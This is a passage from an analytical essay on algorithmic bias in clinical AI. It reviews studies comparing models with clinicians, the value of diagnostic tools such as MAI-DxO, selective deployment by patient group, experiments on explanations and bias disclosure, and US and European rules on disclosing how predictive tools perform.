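A biased model can also distort the data used to train later models. Suppose that doctors have improved from diagnosing 60 of every 100 women with heart failure to diagnosing 75. Their hospital then installs a model trained on the older records, which flags 60, and busy doctors stop looking for the disease in women it doesn't flag. The next year's records show 60 diagnoses again. A new version trained on those records will match them perfectly, so no one will notice that the improvement has been lost. Sepsis labels are vulnerable to the same feedback loop, though Wong's team found no sign of it after the new Epic version arrived.

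A machine's output can also look objective because a machine can't hold racist views, and Sagona and colleagues fear that this will make discriminatory practice look legitimate. The crisis-line experiment by Adam's team provides some evidence for this concern. Clinicians there treated Black and White men alike until they received instructions from a biased model, so the comparison with unaided clinicians favoured refusing the tool.

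Finally, a mistake harms people who already have reason to distrust medicine. Sagona and colleagues note that Black, Hispanic and Native American patients in the United States report lower trust in healthcare, and link this to past injustice and continuing inequity. They use an account of care-seeking in which people consider the likely benefit of care, its likely cost and how staff will treat them, and trust affects all three. A patient who learns that a biased tool has scored her may avoid the clinic as well as the tool. Her missed visits will leave fewer records for training the next model on patients like her.

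All four replies are strong arguments against a hospital installing an untested model, and against a regulator allowing it. They are less useful to a doctor deciding how to treat a particular patient. If she ignores a score, the model still runs everywhere else, and her patient loses any benefit the score would have added. Scale can also help patients. A better label removed most of the bias in the product that Obermeyer's team studied, and a manufacturer can send such a correction to every customer at once, whereas doctors' habits can't be changed that way. The argument about the loop through training data rests on how the systems work, and there is little evidence of how often the loop occurs in hospitals.

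### Models and clinicians on the same cases

The comparative reply assumes that clinicians share the model's bias. Researchers can check this by giving both the same cases. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, did so for bias in the psychologist's sense, where irrelevant information leads to a wrong diagnosis. They gave two versions of ChatGPT 42 written cases from five earlier experiments, in which 265 Dutch residents (doctors in specialist training) had named the most likely disease.

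In some cases the misleading information was part of the patient's story. One patient with stomach cancer, for example, also smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer. Other cases described a disruptive patient. In the remaining experiments the cases stayed the same, but the reader had first considered a similar-looking case or a Wikipedia page about a similar disease.

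| What could mislead | Residents' accuracy, without and with it | GPT-4's accuracy, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting details at the start of the case | 54%, 39% | 58%, 25% |
| Distracting details at the end of the case | 54%, 44% | 58%, 34% |
| Disruptive patient (2017, first experiment) | 64%, 54% | 67%, 50% |
| Disruptive patient (2017, second experiment) | 51%, 41% | 63%, 50% |
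| Earlier look-alike case | 55%, 39% | 75%, 75% |
| Wikipedia page on a look-alike disease | 70%, 56% | 50%, 50% |

Misleading information inside the case lowered the residents' accuracy by 12 points on average and GPT-4's by 21 points, though the difference between them was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. Earlier exposure to look-alikes lowered the residents' accuracy by 15 points and did not affect GPT-4's. That did not always make GPT-4 more accurate than the residents, who were still right more often after reading the Wikipedia page (56% against 50%).

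None of this is bias against a group, but the results for disruptive patients come close. These patients' behaviour included aggression, contempt, avoiding care and distrust of the doctor, and both the residents and GPT-4 did worse with them. If patients from groups that medicine has treated badly show distrust more often, a diagnostician who does worse with distrustful patients will do worse with those groups. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may not have the same weakness.

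Comparisons of models and clinicians give mixed results on which is more biased by race, sex or skin tone. In the skin-disease study by Groh's team, the model did about equally well on every skin tone, while the doctors did worse on dark skin. In the crisis-line study, the unaided clinicians were even-handed, while the model was biased because the researchers had deliberately made it so.

For pain treatment, the evidence doesn't show whether models or doctors are more biased. In the emergency department study, the share of patients who received opioids from doctors was 11 percentage points higher for men than for women. Young and Matthews detected no difference between patients in the models' opioid decisions, but the first of their studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so the models might be as biased as the doctors or not biased at all. The differences between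 models were much larger. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Software and prompt formats also varied, but a patient's treatment depended far more on the system used than on the patient's race, so a doctor who distrusts all of these systems equally overlooks the largest difference between them.

### What refusal costs in late 2026

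In Schmidt's study, residents and ChatGPT were about equally accurate overall, so a resident who refused its advice lost little accuracy. The loss from refusing has since become much larger, at least on difficult diagnoses.

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. But the comparison favored the AI. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, pointed out that the study had only 21 physicians, all generalists, and did not let them use textbooks, colleagues or other resources that doctors use every day.

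On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a new version of its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system works through a simulated case step by step, as a doctor would. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A South Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the detailed figures. On 304 of the journal's hardest cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

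The references narrowed the gap, but it was still 47 points on the hard cases. Even if a generalist with those odds were certain that the system did 40 points worse for her patient's group, she would still do better to follow it, unless she was much more accurate for that group than her average. A shortfall as large as the 32-point gap between old and young patients in the Boston sepsis data would not justify refusing to follow the system here.

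The odds are less extreme in practice. According to the Korean report, TechCrunch objected that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard, so a lone generalist isn't the real alternative. The cases were also simulations, and Microsoft has only now begun research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

An average over all cases also doesn't show how accurate the system is for each subgroup. If one group made up a tenth of the cases, the system could be wrong about every patient in it and still score 83% by getting 92% of the rest right. No one expects a failure that complete, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out. Breaking down the 304 cases by group wouldn't settle much either, because a group with 30 cases and a score of 83% could easily have a true accuracy 13 points higher or lower. That margin is larger than most of the biases that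 worry clinicians. The overall figures strengthen the case against refusing the system for everyone, but they don't show for which patients refusing it would still be justified.

### Using a model only for the groups it serves well

Clinicians can use a model for some patients and not others. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, describe three options for a model that works well for most patients and badly for some. Its makers can delay it until it works for everyone, release it for everyone immediately, or release it only for the groups it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the last option in some cases, as a temporary measure.

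Their easier case is breast cancer. Researchers at Cambridge used the records of almost a million women to build a tool that predicts how patients will fare under different treatments. They left men out. Men make up about one in a hundred cases, their disease differs biologically, and there are too few records to train on. Waiting for those records would deprive many women of a useful tool without helping men, and predictions learned from women could lead men to the wrong treatment.

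Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is the harder case. About 30 light-skinned Americans get it for every dark-skinned one, but dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and do worse. In 2021, Google released an app called DermAssist in Europe to help people identify skin conditions. The darkest skin type appeared in 46 of the 16,530 images used to train the underlying model and one of the 4,146 used to test it. Google said that it had gathered more data before the launch, but there is no public information about how the app performs in use, so Vandersluis and Savulescu argue from a hypothetical. If the app's errors for dark-skinned people are mainly false alarms, they argue, it might still bring more of them to a specialist in time, and its makers should offer it to everyone with separate accuracy figures for each group. If it does dark-skinned people more harm than good, its makers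 should offer it only to light-skinned people while urgently collecting the missing data.

The natural objection is that people who are already worse off would wait the longest. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that applying this principle consistently would deny women the breast cancer tool until men could use it too, which few people would accept. A critic could answer that men, unlike dark-skinned patients, have not suffered historic injustice, but Black men have, and they are more likely to get breast cancer than White men. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree that worse-off groups deserve priority but, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, argue that this priority has limits when the benefit to others is large enough. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the benefit of DermAssist to be that large.

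Their rule fits the break-even calculation, since both depend on whether a group does better with the model than without it. A model can be much less accurate for one group than for another and still pass, if the doctors treating that group are even less accurate without it. A hospital that required equal accuracy instead would withdraw some tools from the patients who gained most from them.

Applying the rule requires dividing patients into the right groups. A hospital that sorted patients only by race would have missed the largest gap in the Boston sepsis data, between old and young patients. Even a correct division can be too coarse, as Roller's mortality model did worse for Black women than for Black patients as a whole. *Generalization*, an article on AI in patient care, distinguishes biological grounds for leaving patients out from social categories, which may carry past discrimination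 into the decision about who gets the tool. If nobody can tell which patients a model fails, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay its use for everyone.

They also insist that selective use be open. Makers should tell excluded patients why they are excluded, give them easier access to specialists, and commit to a date for including them. A hospital could help by running the model silently for those patients, as Tuttle's team did with the sepsis score, so that evidence builds up before anyone acts on the model's output. A doctor who privately gives a score less weight for her Black patients is also practising selective use, but she has no accuracy figures to support it and offers those patients nothing in exchange.

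The objection from injustice still has some force. Leaving care unchanged for dark-skinned patients with melanoma means that they continue to be diagnosed late. The company may also have little incentive to pay for the extra appointments and data collection once it has sold its product to the majority. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge this problem, and want regulators to check that each exclusion has a scientific reason and that the maker keeps to its timetable. They also accept that there may never be enough data for some very small groups, whose temporary exclusion would then become permanent.

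## What information and assurance do to trust

A hospital that wants its staff to use a model for some patients and not for others has to tell them how well it works for each group. This information would also let doctors base their trust on a particular model's bias instead of their opinion of AI in general. They could get it from explanations attached to each prediction, published accuracy figures, tests on their own hospital's patients, courses, or legally required disclosures. Most of these can raise trust, but it is harder to raise trust in sound models while lowering it in biased ones.

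### Explanations of a single prediction

An explanation shows which parts of the input most influenced a prediction, usually as a heatmap on an image or a bar chart of the patient's details. In Jabbour's first experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which 861 clinicians assessed explained AI for medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong answers that the researchers had deliberately included.

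In both studies that found a benefit, the researchers had designed the tool to make clinicians hesitate. One tool added friction between the clinician and the AI's answer, and the other gave explanations that argued for opposing conclusions.

The typical study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as highly prone to error because of their design or size. Two of the better studies found that explanations added little. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and an explanation. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation could be due to chance. In the other, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

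An explanation can also hide a bias even if everything in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), using a model whose only rule was to predict that Black men would fail the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. They recruited 83 people online, none of them chosen for medical knowledge, and asked each to judge whether eight candidates would pass.

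All participants saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate's scores with everyone else's, and the profiles and real exam results of three similar candidates.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. It also followed the model more often when the model was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the others. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. Both groups that saw accuracy statistics rated the model as fairer across races (4.8 on a seven-point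 scale, against 3.9), but ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly.

The model's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it looked, because 94.8% of the candidates in the data passed and predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. Medical accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. About 3.3% of the hospital stays in the Boston sepsis study involved sepsis, so a program that never raised an alert would have been right about 97% of the time.

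Correll's explanations listed race and gender among many other details, but the researchers left out the statistics that would have shown how heavily the model depended on them. Explanations that do show how much each input counted may not help either, according to a 2023 experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024). The 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. They received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on data linking being a woman with late payment. In one version, the model and the participants could see each applicant's gender. In the other, they saw the applicant's university instead, and the women's colleges on the list acted as a stand-in for gender, known as a proxy feature.

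Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant. People who saw the chart were more likely to call the model unfair when one of the bars showed gender, but not when it showed a university instead. In both versions, people with the chart approved fewer women than people without it, so even those who could see that the model used gender moved towards its bias. Goyal's team suspects that explanations helped people to rationalise unfair predictions.

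A bar chart would have worked no better for the care-management product in Obermeyer's study. It would have shown a patient's diagnoses, drugs and past costs, which all seem reasonable inputs, but not that the model was trained to predict spending instead of illness.

### Telling people that a model is biased

After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal's team told them about the model's bias. The model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which failed the "80% rule", an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. Some participants in the university version also saw which colleges were mostly attended by women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. This was close to a test of publishing a model's subgroup performance, though the participants were lay people judging loan applications.

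| Information given | Gender visible: perceived unfairness | Gender visible: decisions | University visible: perceived unfairness | University visible: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Rose | Less fair | No change | Less fair |
| Bias figures only | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Bias figures and list of women's colleges | Not tested | Not tested | Rose | No change |
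| Bias figures, for people who already had explanations | No change | No significant change | Rose | Fairer |

The first row compares people with and without explanations, and the other rows compare the same people before and after the disclosure. Telling participants only that the model was biased changed neither their opinions nor their decisions. Adding the list of colleges changed only their opinions. Participants made fairer decisions when they knew about the bias and could also see how much the college had counted against the applicant they were judging, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

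Even this gain only made up for earlier damage, since people given both explanations and disclosures did not make fairer decisions than people given neither. They were, however, better at recognising the bias. Some participants were unmoved by the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

A newer experiment seems more encouraging. In November 2026, Daish, Dix and colleagues reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that explanations about fairness led 48 lay Americans to make fairer parole decisions. Half the participants were Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women. Each decided on 8 prisoners without AI, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and which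 inputs contributed to it. The researchers constructed the prisoners' profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

For each participant, Daish's team calculated the gap between the shares of Black and White prisoners denied parole, ignoring which group was denied more often. They did the same for men and women. The average gaps were smallest with the charts, which the researchers describe as a significant reduction in bias compared with unaided decisions but a marginal advantage over unexplained AI advice.

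| Condition | Decisions per person | Racial gap | Sex gap | Gap expected from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 22.9 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 11.7 points | 14.0 points |

The last column, which isn't from the study, gives the average racial gap for an unbiased person who tosses a coin for every prisoner. With four Black and four White prisoners, the coin tosses seldom give both groups the same result, and the average gap shrinks as the number of prisoners grows. The coin tosses produce nearly the same racial gaps as the participants' decisions did. Daish's team concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. Participants weren't tossing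 coins, but they were right only about 60% of the time in every condition, so chance must have played a large part in their decisions.

Another reason for caution is that the AI's recommendations were equally good for every group and the bias charts came from a random-number generator, so the charts could not help anyone correct a particular recommendation. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the charts (56.6%) as without them (58.9%). Daish and colleagues say it is unclear why behaviour changed. The charts also made the system significantly harder to use.

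The parole study is therefore weak evidence that explaining bias makes decisions fairer. The one partial success in Goyal's study is better evidence. Where information did not help, it was incomplete. Correll's accuracy statistics did not show who was at a disadvantage. Goyal's bar charts alone showed how much each input counted for one applicant but not the overall pattern, while the bias figures alone showed that the model approved fewer women but not how this had affected the applicant at hand. In Goyal's partially successful condition, participants knew which group the model disfavoured and could see where the bias entered each case. This is much more information than a warning that AI can be biased, and for many medical models nobody has it.

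### From a subgroup figure to a bedside decision

Clinicians have an advantage over the people in these experiments because they know the subject and often have other evidence about the patient. They still have to turn a published figure into a judgement about one person, and a table of sensitivities is not enough to do that.

The Epic sepsis model's sensitivity in Boston was 67% for patients over 69 and 35% for those under 34. If 3.3% of patients in both age groups have sepsis, and one in eight patients without it triggers a false alarm, the lack of an alert lowers the risk from 3.3% to about 1.3% for an older patient but only to about 2.5% for a younger one. A doctor should therefore be much less reassured by the lack of an alert for the younger patient. But if sepsis is half as common in younger patients as in older ones, a younger patient's risk without an alert is about 1.2%, and the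 doctor can treat the two patients alike despite the large gap in sensitivity.

The most useful figure for her would be the share of patients like hers who had the disease although the model raised no alert. Developers can calculate it from the same data as sensitivity. It would need to come with the number of patients it is based on and a plain statement of how the researchers decided who had the disease. Without that statement, the fact sheet for the invented heart-failure model would look reassuring, with 100% sensitivity for both men and women.

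### Testing on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can test a model on its own records, which can also reveal distribution shift. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Most used models supplied by the company that made their record software. Hospitals with better finances and those that built their own models were more likely to run local tests, so patients at poorer hospitals probably had the least protection.

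In federal figures for 2024, about three-quarters of hospitals reported checking for bias. That would be a fast improvement, but a yes on such a survey could mean anything from a yearly audit of every model to a single comparison of two groups.

Even a careful local test may miss a moderate bias. A group that made up 5% of the 1,049 sepsis cases in the Boston study would have only about 52 cases. With a sample that small, the measured sensitivity could be 13 points too high or too low. Most single hospitals would have fewer cases and would need to pool their results with others. Any errors in a hospital's labels would also carry over into the test results.

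For *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026), Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues surveyed 335 people in early 2025. About two-thirds were senior physicians, and most of the rest were researchers or other health workers. Of the 245 who were concerned about algorithmic bias, 82% favoured regular audits and 76% favoured monitoring for disparities in care. The 53 respondents who had seen biased output themselves were more concerned than the others.

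When asked who should regulate language models, 65% of respondents, who could choose more than one answer, chose professional associations and 29% chose technology companies. Two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. These percentages may not hold for clinicians in general, because only 1.5% of the 22,918 people invited replied, and all were on the mailing list of a hospital innovation centre. However, the preference for professional associations is consistent with the AMA survey, in which most physicians wanted a trusted body to validate tools.

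However, the organisations that respondents preferred are not well placed to find bias. A professional association can write a standard, but the developer knows what the model was trained to predict and the hospital has the patients' outcomes. An association's approval would mean little unless both gave it access to that information. If a hospital tests a model but doesn't tell staff the result, managers may still fix or remove the tool, but the test can't help a nurse decide how far to believe an alert. Surveys that count how many hospitals check their models don't show how many told staff what they found.

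### Training staff

Training courses are a common response to both algorithmic bias and automation bias, but there is little evidence that they work. In the Pakistani trial, flawed AI suggestions still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Brief training also has limits. Daish's participants watched a video on how to read the bias charts, and afterwards identified the size of the bias correctly 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. Mistakes about which group is harmed matter most, because a clinician who corrects a score the wrong way adds to the harm. In one study that Ud Din's team reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output, so a course that measures its success by participants' confidence could be making things worse. Correll and colleagues note that even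 self-described AI experts habitually misread explanations.

Teaching staff about the tool they use seems more promising than another general lecture on biased AI. In a few minutes, a ward team could learn that the sepsis label depends on someone having ordered antibiotics and a culture, and that the alert misses most cases in young adults. Hospitals could then compare how teams with and without this lesson respond to the same alerts. The developer would have to disclose these facts, which for most hospitals depends on the law or their contracts.

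### Disclosure rules in the United States

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required makers of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive tools work. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) completed the rule in late 2023, and The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Hospitals must use certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use it.

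HTI-1 listed 31 "source attributes" for each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The list included measures of both fairness and accuracy, but developers could mark results from tests on outside data as unavailable. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the aim as letting users judge whether a tool is fair and valid.

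A clinician interested in bias could have learned a lot from this information. One attribute was whether the tool used specific demographic data, and others described its training and test data. But according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the software could display the information directly, put it in a deeper menu or link to it, so a doctor with an alert on the screen might never see it. The information was probably more useful to people who buy software, such as the chief medical informatics officer in Xu and Babaian's interviews, whose hospital was holding back tools partly because vendors disclosed so little.

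ONC's new rule, HTI-5, released on October 26, 2026, eliminates the requirement for these disclosures, often called AI model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The proposed version would have removed 34. According to the GAO report *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with three of its instructions following on January 1, so the duty to disclose has only a few weeks left.

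Supporters and critics disagree about whether model cards were worth having. ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time for the needs of the doctors and hospitals they serve, and that more competition will give those customers more choice. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its case for the proposal. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared a model card to a nutrition label in a February letter about the proposal.

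The experiments give some support to ONC's point about clinical utility, since people seldom made fairer decisions when they got more information. But the cards had been compulsory for less than two years, and bedside use is the wrong way to judge them. A nutrition label can help a school choose its suppliers even if no pupil reads it. Developers may keep publishing the information, and hospitals can demand it in contracts, though a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

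### Non-discrimination law and the European AI Act

Hospitals and doctors' practices in the United States also have a duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patients, whether or not they use AI. From May 1, 2025, the rule required organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

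That search would have found the old kidney equation but missed the product in Obermeyer's study, which did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a product, but someone has to discover the bias first. HTI-5 also makes the search harder, because hospitals that could look up a tool's use of demographic data among the source attributes will soon have to ask the vendor. The Section 1557 rule does not require a hospital to tell its staff what it finds, so bedside clinicians learn the results only if the hospital decides to share them.

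The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring the figures a clinician needs. It classes AI in most medical devices that require outside approval as high-risk. Makers of such devices must check their data for biases and, where appropriate, report in the instructions for use how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Users must be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias.

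The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the start of these duties for medical devices, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year. As of December 2026, they do not yet bind any medical device maker. Once they do, a radiologist in Amsterdam might learn from the manual how well a program reads scans from women or from patients over 80. However, the phrase "where appropriate" allows omissions, and the manual goes to the hospital, which would still have to point the radiologist to the relevant line.
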